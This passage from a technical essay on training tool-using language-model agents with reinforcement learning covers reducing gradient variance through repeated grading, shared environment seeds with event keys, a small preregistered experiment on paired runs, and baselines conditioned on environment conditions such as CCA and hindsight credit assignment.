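times, as long as the grading errors are independent. If a run costs 190 times as much as a grading, roughly the ratio in Du and colleagues' experiment, and grading adds a tenth as much variance as the run, the answer is about four gradings.

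The same formula gives the number of runs per schedule, with C as the cost of setting up a schedule, c as the cost of a run, V₁ as the variance between schedules and V₂ as the variance within them. If setting up a schedule cost as much as eight booking runs, four runs per schedule would be best.

Developers can start by grading a sample of finished work several times, on different machines, and fixing any grader that is consistently wrong. If the grades are stable, grading again is wasteful, and developers should put their resources into new runs under new schedules. Continuations are worthwhile when the environment can be restored and a few decisions are likely to matter a lot.

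Spreading continuations over several decisions is probably better than repeating them at one. With four continuations per run, Li and colleagues reached 36.2 per cent when they tested four steps once each, 35.8 per cent with two steps twice each, and 35.0 per cent with one step four times. These figures also come from single training runs, so the 0.4-point difference between the first two could be chance.

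## Giving compared runs the same environment seed

If a simulator can repeat its faults, developers can give every run in a group the same environment seed. Each run still samples its own actions, but a tool that is down for one run is down for all of them. These are called paired runs, and the general technique is common random numbers.

Suppose a group consists of two hasty booking runs. If they have separate environment schedules, the tool may work for one and fail for the other, and training then rewards one and penalises the other for the same behaviour. If they share a schedule, both succeed or both fail, so training neither rewards nor penalises either run.

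### How shared luck cancels

The variance of the difference between two rewards is

Var(R₁ − R₂) = Var(R₁) + Var(R₂) − 2 Cov(R₁, R₂)

With separate schedules, the two runs are independent, so the covariance is zero and the total is 2 Var(R). With a shared schedule ω, both runs have the same average reward m(ω), and their covariance is the variance between schedules, Var(m(ω)). That variance is a fraction λ of the total, where λ is the luck share, so

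Var(R₁ − R₂) = 2 Var(R) · (1 − λ)

The luck share λ in the booking example is 1/3, so using the same schedule for both runs reduces the variance of the difference from 0.375 to 0.25. Matching this precision with separate schedules would take 1/(1 − λ), or 1.5, times as many comparisons. For Sakib's back-office agent, this factor is about 1.5 to 1.6 before training and 1.8 to 2.1 afterwards, based on the measured luck shares.

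The saving applies only to comparisons. For estimating the average success rate, new schedules for every run work better, as the previous section showed.

Two runs of the same policy on a shared schedule can't have a negative covariance, because Var(m(ω)) is never negative, but two specific actions can. Suppose again that only one of two booking sites is working. On a shared schedule, one site succeeds and the other fails, so the difference in reward is either +1 or −1 and has a variance of 1, compared with 0.5 on separate schedules.

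Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the same warning about negative correlation. He compared two tax policies in a simulated economy, training each with the same 22 random seeds, and the correlations between their outcomes were all positive, ranging from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, pairing the runs in the analysis made the confidence interval for the effect on income per person ten times narrower.

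The agent's own sampling has to stay independent during training. If two runs shared both the environment's randomness and the model's, they would be identical, leaving nothing to compare. In evaluation, where the aim is to compare two models, the models can share sampling randomness. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) gave different models the same random numbers for choosing tokens. On standard benchmarks, they needed up to 75 per cent fewer samples to reach the same conclusions.

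### Earlier uses in reinforcement learning

Common random numbers date from simulations in the 1950s. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) applied them to choosing a policy. The method needs a simulator that takes its random numbers as input instead of generating them itself. The developer draws a set of random sequences, called scenarios, in advance and tests every candidate policy on the same set. A policy's average score then stays the same from one test to the next, so an ordinary optimisation program can search for the best policy. Ng and Jordan used the method to teach a simulated rider to balance and steer a bicycle.

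A policy that does well on a few fixed scenarios may suit only those scenarios. Paired training of agents reduces this risk by drawing a new schedule for every group. Ng and Jordan prove that, with finitely many actions, the number of scenarios needed for reliable estimates depends on how flexible the policies are, not on how complicated the environment is.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses common random numbers to compare single actions. Its "vine" method returns to a state the agent reached earlier, tries several actions there, and continues from each with the same sequence of random numbers. This makes the estimates of each action's advantage much less noisy for a given number of samples, but it takes many more simulator calls and requires a simulator that can restore any state.

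The vine method scored higher than ordinary sampling on two of seven Atari games, lower on four and the same on one. Each result came from a single training run, and the experiment did not test common random numbers separately from the branching.

### Why one seed is not enough

The obvious way to give compared runs the same luck is to start each run's simulator with the same random seed. The simulator then generates the same sequence of random numbers in every run, but it uses them in the order that calls arrive. Once two runs make different calls, the same request can receive different random numbers in each run.

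Suppose a tool call fails whenever its random number is below 0.25, and the agent has to book a room and then a taxi. Only one of the two runs checks the room booking.

| Call | Run with a check, one seed | Run without a check, one seed | Either run, event keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the room | 0.62, works | 0.62, works | 0.62, works |
| Check the room | 0.91, works | Not called | 0.48, works |
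| Book the taxi | 0.10, fails | 0.91, works | 0.77, works |

With one seed, the check uses the random number that would have gone to the taxi request. The taxi booking then fails only in the more careful run, so training penalises the check.

Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, describe the same problem in simulated epidemics. If a vaccine protects one person, the program doesn't draw that person's incubation period. Everyone later in the list then gets a different random number, and someone may catch the disease because a stranger was vaccinated. This makes the comparison between the simulations invalid, even though each simulation is still valid by itself. The mismatched random numbers can even make the comparison noisier than separate seeds would.

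Buffalo and colleagues recommend event keys. The simulator uses a fixed function to compute a random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "taxi booking, first attempt". The same seed and label always give the same number, whatever happened earlier in the run.

In Sakib's simulator, the label consists of the tool, the resource (such as a particular order) and the number of times the agent has already made that call. Without the repeat number, a retry would get the same draw as the first attempt, so no brief fault would ever clear. If the label included the wording of a request, an agent could escape an outage by rephrasing. Sakib's first version used the call's position in the run, which brings back the problem in the table. He lists this among the defects he later fixed.

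Choosing the label also means deciding which events count as the same. Suppose two runs try different hotels. If failures come from a shared booking service, both requests should get the same draw, so the label should leave out the hotel. If each hotel has its own unreliable server, the label should include it. Buffalo and colleagues stress that software cannot make this modelling decision automatically.

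Event keys align the random draws across runs, but the consequences of those draws can still differ. A run that has already triggered a rate limit will have a request refused where another run will not, and a run that retries uses draws that the others never reach.

Good alignment can greatly reduce the computing needed. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) compared aligned draws with a single shared seed in three health simulations. When a treatment to prevent severe bleeding after childbirth reached 10 per cent of mothers, aligned draws reduced the number of simulations needed to measure its effect on deaths with the same precision by a factor of 38. At 90 per cent coverage, the reduction was only a factor of three, because the treatment changed much more of what happened.

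### What developers cannot seed

Runs can be paired only if the experimenter controls the source of the randomness. Experimenters can't control which advertisements, prices and bot checks appear on a live website, or when a hosted service fails. Starting runs at the same time exposes them to the same long faults, such as outages, but doesn't match the other random events.

A flaky test can also be hard to seed. Developers can give every run in a group the same test order and computer clock settings, so that errors from those causes affect all the runs equally, but they have less control over a race between two processes.

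Developers can only partly control customers simulated by a language model, because the customers' replies depend on what the agent says. Developers who run the customer model themselves could share the random numbers it uses to sample each token across a group of runs, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues did when comparing models. Two agents that asked the same question would then be more likely to get the same answer, but no one has tested this in agent training.

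The environment seed also does not control the rounding errors that can make runs diverge even at temperature 0. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis that attributes most of this variation to changing server load. The analysis comes with code designed to give the same results however many requests a server processes together. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), a paper on training agents, sets one environment seed for each training run but does not claim that its distributed computation or its environments repeat exactly. Setting a single seed helps others repeat an experiment, but it does not by itself pair the runs in a group.

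### Clearer comparisons, noisier updates

Pairing does not change the average update of the leave-one-out method. The other runs' rewards depend on the same schedule as the run they are compared with, but the proof in the first section holds even when the baseline depends on random events in the environment, because the score still averages zero over the agent's own sampling once the schedule is fixed. Sakib proves this and also shows that subtracting the group mean shrinks the average update by the same factor, (G − 1)/G, with or without pairing. The guarantee does not extend to GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

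The variance of the update is less predictable. For a group of two, the leave-one-out update is

g = ½ · (R₁ − R₂) · (S₁ − S₂)

so a difference in reward matters only if the scores differ too. In the booking example, the score is +0.5 for careful and −0.5 for hasty. The last two columns give the average squared difference in reward.

| Methods in the group | Probability | Difference in score | Separate schedules | Shared schedule |
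|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both hasty | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The reduction from 0.375 to 0.25 comes entirely from groups with two hasty runs, which don't affect the update because their scores cancel. In groups with one careful and one hasty run, the careful run succeeds on any schedule, so sharing a seed doesn't cancel any luck. The variance of the update is therefore 0.046875 with or without a shared seed.

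With larger groups, pairing makes the booking agent's updates noisier. For eight runs, the variance more than triples, from 0.0050 to 0.0167. All eight runs succeed when the tool is healthy, which makes the update zero, but every hasty run fails when it is faulty, and the update is large. Separate schedules mix healthy and faulty tools within each group, which gives most groups a moderate update.

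This example has only one parameter, whereas a language model has millions or more. Much of what an agent writes also does not affect the outcome. Suppose each booking run includes irrelevant fifty-fifty choices, such as whether to write "Hello" or "Hi", each with its own parameter. The updates to these parameters are pure noise, and pairing reduces the variance of each from 0.0067 to 0.0045. With six or more such choices, pairing lowers the total variance of the update.

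The update to the parameter that controls the choice between careful and hasty is still noisier than before. Lower total variance therefore does not guarantee that the agent learns the important decision faster.

### An exact condition for grading errors

Sakib works out exactly when pairing reduces total variance for one simple kind of noise, in which the grader rejects correct work with probability q and never accepts failed work. Let r be a run's true outcome, g_c the update the group would get from a perfect grader after subtracting the group mean, and S̄ the group's average score.

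In a paired group, the grader either judges every run correctly or rejects them all. The update is then g_c with probability 1 − q, and zero otherwise, so its average squared length is

(1 − q) · E‖g_c‖²

When each run gets its own grading error, the average squared length is

(1 − q)² · E‖g_c‖² + q(1 − q) · E[Σ rᵢ ‖Sᵢ − S̄‖²] / G²

The average update is the same in both designs, so whichever has the smaller squared length has the smaller variance. For any q strictly between 0 and 1, pairing wins when

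E‖g_c‖² < E[Σ rᵢ ‖Sᵢ − S̄‖²] / G²

The left side is the size of the correct update, which a shared grading error eliminates. The right side measures how much the successful runs' scores differ from the group average. Separate grading errors randomly push the model towards or away from those differences.

Pairing does well when the scores have equal length and are at right angles to one another, so that no two runs push the parameters in related directions. If k of the G runs truly succeed, the left side is proportional to k(G − k) and the right side to k(G − 1), so pairing does better when at least two runs succeed and the designs tie otherwise. With four successes in a group of eight, the ratio of the left side to the right is 16 to 28. If all eight succeed, it is 0 to 56, because a perfect grader would produce no update and separate errors can only add false contrasts.

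Sakib's counterexample returns to a single parameter. An agent chooses with equal probability between an action that always succeeds and one that always fails. The scores are again +0.5 and −0.5, each group has eight runs, and q is 10 per cent.

| Quantity | Separate errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the difference in reward | 0.495 | 0.450 |
| Variance of the update | 0.002615 | 0.005845 |

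Giving compared runs the same environment seed makes the comparison of rewards 9 per cent less noisy but the update 2.2 times as noisy. All the successful runs took the same action, so their scores are identical and separate errors do little harm, but a shared error removes a large, correct update.

### A preregistered experiment

Sakib tested which of these cases is closer to a real agent using Qwen3.5-2B, the small model used in the thirteen-tool back-office agent. He preregistered the study on 8 September 2026, fixing his hypotheses and criteria for success in a timestamped document.

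In one condition, faults affected a quarter of eligible tool calls. In the other, the tools worked but the grader rejected 10 per cent of correct results. In each condition, Sakib trained three agents with paired runs and three with independent schedules. Two more agents trained without noise. Training lasted 100 steps, each with 24 tasks and eight runs per task. Paired and independent agents with the same seed saw the same tasks in the same order.

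The main measure was the true success rate, checked every 20 steps and averaged over all of training. This average reflects both how quickly an agent learns and how well it performs by the end. Pairing would pass if it raised the average by at least 3 percentage points and improved it for all three seeds.

| Condition and measure | Paired | Independent | Difference for each seed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
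| Tool faults, average over training | 62.9% | 59.2% | +5.4, −0.2, +5.9 |
| Tool faults, final test | 66.8% | 61.8% | +4.0, +1.0, +10.2 |
| Grading errors, average over training | 86.4% | 86.2% | +0.1, +2.0, −1.3 |
| Grading errors, final test | 89.4% | 88.0% | +0.3, +2.7, +1.2 |

Both conditions missed the criterion. Under tool faults, the average gain of 3.7 points was large enough, but one seed showed a slight loss, and the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.4 to +7.8 points. Under grading errors, the average gain was 0.3 points, with an interval from −2.9 to +3.3.

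The final result under tool faults looks better for pairing. Agents trained without faults scored 56.4 per cent on the same test, so training with faults added about 5 points and pairing added about 5 more. But with only three seeds, a t-test on the final differences would give a result at least this strong about one time in five even if pairing had no effect.

One of the six fault-trained agents also came from a pilot. Sakib disclosed that he had finished this paired run and knew its results before the registration. Without that seed, the average gain over training would be 2.9 points, just under his margin.

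Pairing did pass two secondary tests. In one, the first attempt at every change to the database failed, so the agent had to retry. Paired agents were ahead by an average of 5.4 points in the middle and later part of training, although the interval of −1.0 to +12.2 includes zero. By the end, the lead was 3.5 points, and for one seed the paired agent was 9.5 points behind. The other test used two kinds of fault absent from training. The paired agents scored 79.5 per cent and the independent ones 77.2, which met Sakib's criterion that pairing be no more than 3 points worse.

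Results can also change with hardware. Sakib retrained one of the paired agents with the same settings, seed and data but on another type of processor, and its average over training rose from 85.2 to 90.2 per cent. Each comparison in the table used the same hardware on both sides, but this 5-point change is larger than the average effect of pairing over training in either condition.

### Less noise without clearly faster learning

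Sakib also directly measured the variance of the update for both designs. He did this by freezing the model at eight points from two of the paired training runs under tool faults and generating new runs.

| Noise | Reduction in update variance from pairing |
|---|---|
| Tool faults | 40 to 63% |
| Grading errors | 21 to 30% |

These figures are for updates that subtract only the group mean. Pairing lowered the variance at all eight points, unlike in the one-parameter counterexample. The left side of the exact condition for grading errors was only 0.19 to 0.27 times the right side. The reduction was smaller for grading errors partly because they caused only 29 to 37 per cent of the variance without pairing. Most of the rest came from differences between tasks and from the model's sampling.

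The actual training also divided by the standard deviation and weighted runs to correct for small differences between the software that generated them and the software that computed the updates. A measurement closer to this procedure gave less consistent results under tool faults, ranging from a 63 per cent reduction to a 4 per cent increase at one point.

Six of the eight measurements came from the seed for which pairing showed no advantage over the course of training (−0.2 points). The smallest reduction under tool faults, 40 per cent, came at the start of that run, and the largest, 63 per cent, came at its end. This agent's updates were much less noisy, but it did not learn faster than its independent counterpart.

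The lower variance may also overstate the benefit of pairing. In theory, both designs should produce about the same average update. But by the end of that training run, the measured average update was about half as long for paired groups as for independent ones. Sakib gives no margin of error for these lengths, and much of the gap could be sampling error, since the estimates reuse 64 runs for each of 16 tasks. If some of the gap is real, pairing reduced the learning signal as well as the variance.

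### Fewer contrasts and fewer schedules

Pairing also leaves more groups with nothing to compare. Under tool faults, 52 to 54 per cent of paired groups had eight identical rewards, compared with about 13 per cent of independent groups. Roughly three in ten paired groups had eight successes, and two in ten had eight failures. On average, 11 of the 24 groups in a step contributed to the update with pairing, compared with 21 when groups were independent.

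Whether this is a loss depends on what caused the missing contrasts. When the noise came from grading errors, pairing removed false contrasts. More than half of the groups with eight correct runs had mixed rewards when each run had its own grading error, but none of the 3,989 such groups did with pairing. Across all paired groups, 57 to 62 per cent had no contrast, close to the 56 to 59 per cent in training without noise.

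With tool faults, some of the missing contrasts would have been useful. In the booking example, a careful run that succeeds despite a faulty tool scores higher than a hasty run that meets one and fails. Independent groups often contain both runs, but a paired group can contain both only if the shared tool is faulty. Other missing contrasts would have reflected only luck, such as one hasty run succeeding while another fails. Sakib's counts do not separate the two kinds.

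Some training methods, though not his, throw away groups whose rewards are all the same and generate new ones. At his rates, such a method would generate an average of about 2.1 paired groups to get one with mixed rewards, compared with 1.15 independent groups.

A paired batch also covers fewer circumstances. Each of Sakib's training steps used 24 schedules instead of 192. If an outage occurs in one schedule in twenty, 29 per cent of paired steps would contain no outage, while an independent step would almost always include one.

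When the outage does occur in a paired group, however, that group is more informative, because all eight runs face it and the comparison shows which responses work. When it occurs in an independent group, it affects only one run 83 per cent of the time, and the comparison is then mainly between an unlucky run and seven luckier ones.

Pairing is therefore most promising when the environment causes much of the variation but the agent's actions still affect whether a run on a given schedule succeeds. It helps little when the schedule decides the result for every run. Developers can check this before training by running a sample of tasks with and without pairing and counting the groups with mixed rewards. Pairing needs no extra runs, though adding event keys to an existing simulator may take considerable work.

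The evidence so far comes from one 2-billion-parameter model in one synthetic office, with a fault mixture that Sakib adjusted until luck had a substantial effect. He planned to test other noise levels and an outside benchmark but did not. His tasks were also short, and the benefit may fade in longer runs as the agents' paths separate. Klein and colleagues saw the benefit fade in simulations of an HIV prevention programme. With aligned draws, measuring the infections prevented over 5 years took 24 times fewer simulations, but measuring those prevented over 50 years took only 1.4 times fewer, because by then the programme had affected almost everyone.

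## Baselines conditioned on what the environment did

Runs with different luck can be compared fairly if the baseline accounts for each run's luck. In the booking example, the training procedure can replace the constant baseline of 0.75 with the average reward for the tool's state during that run, which is 1 when the tool is healthy and 0.5 when it is faulty. The agent never sees the baseline, so it can use facts that emerge only after the run, such as an outage recorded in the provider's log.

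| Method | Tool | Reward | Reward minus 0.75 | Reward minus average for that tool state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | healthy | 1 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Careful | faulty | 1 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Hasty | healthy | 1 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Hasty | faulty | 0 | −0.75 | −0.50 |

When the tool works, the careful run and the lucky hasty run no longer earn any credit, because either method would have worked. With scores of +0.5 for careful and −0.5 for hasty, the four contributions to the update are now 0, +0.25, 0 and +0.25. Their average is still 0.125, but the variance halves, from 0.03125 to 0.015625. The average update is now two standard errors from zero after 4 runs instead of 8. If the tool failed in only one run out of twenty, reaching two standard errors would take 76 runs instead of 152.

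Runs in a paired group share the same schedule, so the other runs already provide a rough baseline of this kind. But pairing also changes which schedules appear in the batch, and Sakib treats pairing and conditioned baselines as different interventions. The difference between them is large for eight booking runs.

| Schedules | Baseline | Variance of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Average of the other runs | 0.0050 |
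| Shared | Average of the other runs | 0.0167 |
| Separate | 0.75, known in advance | 0.0039 |
| Separate | 1 or 0.5 by tool state, known in advance | 0.0020 |

The bottom row combines a fair comparison with a variety of schedules. Its weakness is that someone has to know or estimate the averages.

### Input-driven environments

Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues developed the general theory in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (2018). In an input-driven environment, the next state depends on the current state, the agent's action and an outside input. The next input depends only on earlier inputs, so the agent cannot influence it.

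The main example is a program that tries to keep waiting times short by sending each incoming job to one of two servers based on their queue lengths. If a burst of large jobs arrives after a good decision, the queues grow and the reward is poor. A light stream of jobs can make a bad decision look good. A baseline that uses only the queue lengths cannot distinguish these cases.

Mao and colleagues let the baseline depend on both h, what the agent has observed when it acts, and z, the whole sequence of future inputs. They prove that this baseline, b(h, z), does not bias the update, for the same reason that a shared schedule does not. The action doesn't affect the inputs, so knowing z leaves the agent's action probabilities unchanged and the score still averages zero.

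The baseline that minimises the variance weights each action by the squared length of its score:

b*(h, z) = E[‖S‖² · Q(h, a, z)] / E[‖S‖²]

Here Q(h, a, z) is the expected reward for action a under those inputs. When careful and hasty are equally likely, their scores have the same length, and b* equals the expected reward. When one action is rare, b* and the expected reward can differ greatly. Suppose the booking agent is careful 90 per cent of the time and the tool is faulty. The expected reward is 0.9, but the scores are +0.1 for careful and −0.9 for hasty, which makes b* only 0.1. With b* as the baseline, both actions contribute 0.09 to the update. With 0.9 as the baseline, careful contributes 0.01 and hasty 0.81, so the average update is still 0.09 but individual updates vary much more. Mao and colleagues still use the expected reward in practice because it is simpler.

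Learning such a baseline is hard when z is a long sequence. They first tried a recurrent neural network that reads the inputs in order, but it gave no significant improvement over an ordinary baseline. Two other methods worked, both of which need a simulator or recorded data that can repeat an input sequence:

- Train on a fixed set of sequences, with a separate value network for each. This becomes impractical when the agent needs many sequences to learn a general skill.
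- Train one general value network and adapt it to each new sequence. The agent runs several times on the sequence, half of the runs adapt the network, and the adapted network supplies the baseline for the other half. The halves then swap roles, so no run's reward enters its own baseline.

In the two-server example, the new baseline reduced the variance of the update by a factor of 50 and raised the test reward by 33 per cent. Only the agent trained with it came close to the best policy, which is to pick the shorter queue. In larger load-balancing and video-streaming tasks, it raised test rewards by 25 to 33 per cent. In both tasks, the agent did worse than a hand-written rule with the ordinary baseline and better than the rule with the new one. Three simulated robots, which had to cope with random wind, floating tiles or a moving target, earned at least 25 per cent more reward with the new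 baseline, and up to three times as much. All the larger experiments tested agents on input sequences they had not seen in training.

A factor of 50 is unlikely for tool-using agents. The job sizes varied so much that a few enormous jobs dominated the waiting time, whereas a reward of 0 or 1 leaves less room for luck. A baseline equal to the average reward under each schedule removes only the share of the variance in reward that is due to luck. For Sakib's back-office agent, that share was about a third before training and about half afterwards.

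### When the information depends on the action

The proof requires that, given everything the agent had observed when it acted, the information in the baseline is independent of the action:

P(z | h, a) = P(z | h)

It does not matter whether the information arrived before or after the action.

Suppose the booking agent either reads the tool's documentation or guesses the date format, with probability 1/2 each. Half the guesses are wrong, and then the tool returns an "invalid date" error and the run fails. A developer might mistake this error for bad luck and use a baseline of 0 for runs with the error and 1 for runs without it.

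| Choice | Error | Probability | Reward | Reward minus 0.75 | Reward minus average for that error state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | No | 1/2 | 1 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Guess | No | 1/4 | 1 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Guess | Yes | 1/4 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 |

The average update is 0.125 in favour of reading when the baseline is constant. Conditioning the baseline on the error reduces that average to zero, so the agent never learns to avoid the error, no matter how many runs it trains on.

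Suppose the tool accepts day-first dates on some days and month-first dates on others, and a guessing agent always writes the day first. The developer could safely use the accepted format in the baseline instead, because the agent has no influence over it. The credits would then be the same as in the first table of this section.

Using the transcript to identify faults can cause a milder version of the same problem. In the original booking example, only the careful agent checks its booking, so a tool fault is visible only in careful runs. A baseline conditioned on visible faults would be 1 for runs with a visible fault and 2/3 for all others, which would shrink the average update from 0.125 to 0.083. Using the simulator's record of the tool's state avoids this bias.

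In a run with many actions, the condition applies to each action separately. If the agent provokes an error at call 5, the baseline for call 20 may use that error because it is already part of the history, but the baseline for call 5 may not. A single baseline for the whole run may use only information that none of the run's actions influenced.

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to training reasoning models. Its method predicts a problem's success rate from the model's internal states as the model writes a response. Those states depend on the response, so using them in that response's baseline would bias the update. The method instead generates two responses to each problem and uses the states from each one to set the other's baseline. This would also keep a tool-using agent's update unbiased, but unless the two runs shared a schedule,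 each run's baseline would contain no information about the faults that run met.

### Learning which events to treat as luck

Developers do not always have a list of exogenous events, so Counterfactual Credit Assignment (CCA) is meant to extract the relevant information from the run itself. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) introduces the method with a football match. Alice joins a team of strangers, plays badly and wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. Before the match, Alice could only guess that her team had a 50 per cent chance of winning. A baseline that included Megan's skill would be close to 1, so Alice's mistakes would get almost no credit for the win. This baseline is valid because Megan's skill did not depend on how Alice played.

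CCA trains several neural networks together.

1. A hindsight network reads the whole run, including everything after the action, and produces a numerical summary, Φ.
2. A value network predicts the reward from the agent's situation and Φ. Its errors train the hindsight network to make Φ informative.
3. A third network tries to predict from the situation and Φ which action the agent took.
4. A penalty trains the hindsight network to remove whatever makes that prediction better than the policy's own probabilities.
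5. The policy learns from the reward minus the value network's prediction.

The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

Σ π(a | h) · log [π(a | h) / P(a | h, Φ)]

It is zero only if Φ reveals nothing about the action beyond what the situation reveals. Mesnard and colleagues prove that the update is then unbiased and that the credits have no more variance than with an ordinary baseline.

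Mesnard and colleagues first tested CCA on a one-step task in which the agent had to match a number while random noise changed its reward. After acting, the agent received a feedback signal that mixed the number, the action and the noise. As the noise grew, ordinary policy-gradient training got much worse, while CCA was mostly unaffected. But with very little noise, CCA did worse than ordinary training, because Φ still held traces of the action and the method attributed some of the agent's own effect to chance. Weakening the penalty on these traces made performance much worse. If the action can be fully recovered from Φ, every action gets zero credit, as with the "invalid date" error. The researchers compare this to learned helplessness.

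In a longer task, the agent had to pick up a key, collect ten apples in a second room and then open a door. Opening the door earned 1 point, while each apple earned 1 or 10, depending on the run. This variation in the apple rewards made the value of picking up the key hard to detect. CCA learned to open the door quickly and consistently, while an ordinary actor-critic method needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80 per cent chance of doing so. When every apple was worth 1 point, both methods solved the task.

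The last experiment combined up to six tasks in one run, some with large rewards and some with small ones. CCA solved them all in under 500 million steps. After 2 billion steps, the actor-critic method had learned only the tasks with large rewards.

Making Φ informative about the reward but not about the action is difficult, because the events that best predict the reward are often consequences of the action. A weak penalty lets information about the action into the baseline, while a very strong one may remove so much information from Φ that only an ordinary baseline remains. Mesnard and colleagues note that exact independence is hard to achieve, so they allow a small tolerance.

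This balance would probably be harder to achieve with language-model agents. A confirmation page that names a hotel reveals which hotel the agent chose, and many other traces of an action are less obvious. If the action-predicting network were too weak to detect them, the penalty would be low even though the baseline was biased.

Mesnard and colleagues also give a correction for information that does depend on the action. The correction multiplies the baseline by π(a | h) / P(a | h, Φ). This restores the correct average as long as Φ does not rule out any action the agent might have taken, but the ratio can add variance.

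### What an outcome reveals about an action

Hindsight Credit Assignment (HCA) uses a similar ratio without trying to hide the action. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, ask how likely the action was, given the outcome that followed. If the outcome makes the action no more or less likely than it was under the policy, the action was irrelevant to it. One version uses the final reward as the outcome and gives the credit

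(1 − π(a | h) / P(a | h, R)) · R

Two-thirds of successful booking runs are careful and one-third are hasty.

| Run | Policy's probability | Probability given the reward | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, succeeded | 1/2 | 2/3 | +0.25 |
| Hasty, succeeded | 1/2 | 1/3 | −0.50 |
| Hasty, failed | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

The average credit is +0.25 for careful and −0.25 for hasty, which are the true advantages. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that the update is unbiased in general, although its baseline depends on the run's own reward. The variance here is 0.0078, half that of the tool-state baseline.

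That result assumes that the probabilities in the third column are exact. For rewards of 0 and 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(a | h, R = 1) / π(a | h) = Q(h, a) / V(h)

The method therefore requires knowing how often each action succeeds, which is what the agent was being trained to learn. Luck makes these probabilities hard to measure, as it does success rates.

Harutyunyan and colleagues encountered this problem in a small task where the first decision determined the final reward and random rewards arrived in between. The version of their method that uses the total reward did about as well as an ordinary policy-gradient method, because it had to model the noise. A second version, which estimates how likely the action was given a later state, handled the noise best. The intermediate states did not depend on the first decision, so their rewards did not affect the credit it gave that decision. But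 in another task, where the agent couldn't tell the relevant states apart, only the version based on the total reward improved on ordinary training. In Mesnard and colleagues' experiments, both versions did worse than CCA in the noisy key-and-door task and learned almost nothing about the tasks with small rewards in the mixed runs.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to language models. Its method, HCAPO, adds the successful final state to the model's prompt and has the same model recompute the probability of each action it took. HCAPO divides each recomputed probability by the average over the run, because the original probability of an action is hard to calculate when actions are free text. It multiplies this ratio by the run's reward to get a step-level score, which it normalises and adds to the usual GRPO advantage.

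| Task, 7-billion-parameter model | GRPO | GiGPO | HCAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| WebShop | 66.1% | 72.8% | 73.8% |

The GRPO and GiGPO figures come from an earlier paper, and HCAPO's lead over GiGPO is smaller than the reported variation between seeds. HCAPO's extra calculation took 8.3 per cent of the training time. In WebShop, its runs shortened to an average of about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO.

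HCAPO does not account for chance in the environment. If an outage ruins a well-executed run, the reward is 0, so every action's hindsight score is also 0 and the scores do not distinguish sound decisions from poor ones. In the booking table above, the correct result depends on giving the successful hasty run a credit of −0.50. HCAPO sets negative hindsight signals in successful runs to zero, so this lucky run keeps all of its GRPO credit. A careful run could still receive more credit, but only if the model rated hasty requests as less likely to lead to success. A prompt that describes one successful booking gives no evidence of how often such requests fail.

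Tan and colleagues tested household tasks, shopping and question answering with a search tool, and did not add tool faults. The limitations they list concern the model's reasoning ability and the unfamiliar prompt.

### Using logs of the environment

For tool-using agents, the most direct approach is to record exogenous conditions and give them to the baseline, although some records that look suitable are not.

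| Record | Safe for a whole-run baseline? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outage in a provider's log | Usually | Unsafe if the agent's own traffic caused it |
| Page version assigned at random | Yes | The site chose it independently of the agent |
| Simulated user's starting profile | Yes | The developer fixed it before the run |
| User's frustration at the end | No | It depends on how the agent behaved |
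| Refusal because of a rate limit | No | The agent may have sent too many requests |
| Number of faults met | No | An agent that makes more calls meets more faults |

Developers then have to estimate the average reward for each condition. The simplest way is to compare a run only with other runs of the same task that met the same condition. This works poorly for rare events because, with separate schedules, a rare outage usually affects only one run in a group, so there is no similar run to compare it with. Leaving that run out does not favour any action, but it discards evidence about how to handle outages.

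Developers can avoid this by assigning the same condition to a whole group, as in the previous section. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) gives every run in a GRPO group the same simulated user personality and varies the personality between groups. Otherwise, a run with an impatient user could get a lower reward than a run with an easier one, even if the assistant's answers were equally good.

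The alternative is to pool evidence across groups. A value model could predict the success rate from the task and a short description of the conditions, such as "booking service down". The description has to be fairly general because a complete schedule may never occur twice. Leaving out details only makes the baseline less precise.

An imprecise prediction does not bias the update, as long as the baseline's inputs meet the independence condition and the model makes the prediction before it learns from that run. If the model predicts 0.9 when the booking tool is healthy and 0.6 when it is faulty, instead of 1 and 0.5, the average update is still 0.125. Its variance is 0.018, compared with 0.031 for the constant baseline. This approach therefore tolerates prediction errors better than Pan and Schölkopf's regression, which gives the wrong advantages when its fault probabilities are wrong.

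With a value model, developers would also not need to run each task many times to get a baseline. In an experiment with fixed baselines, Choi and colleagues found that, for the same total number of responses, sampling one response per problem gave a less noisy update than sampling eight per problem on one-eighth as many problems. Their predictor is a linear regression on signals the model already computes, so it adds little computation. Logged conditions could serve as extra inputs, but their experiments used reasoning problems and did not test this.

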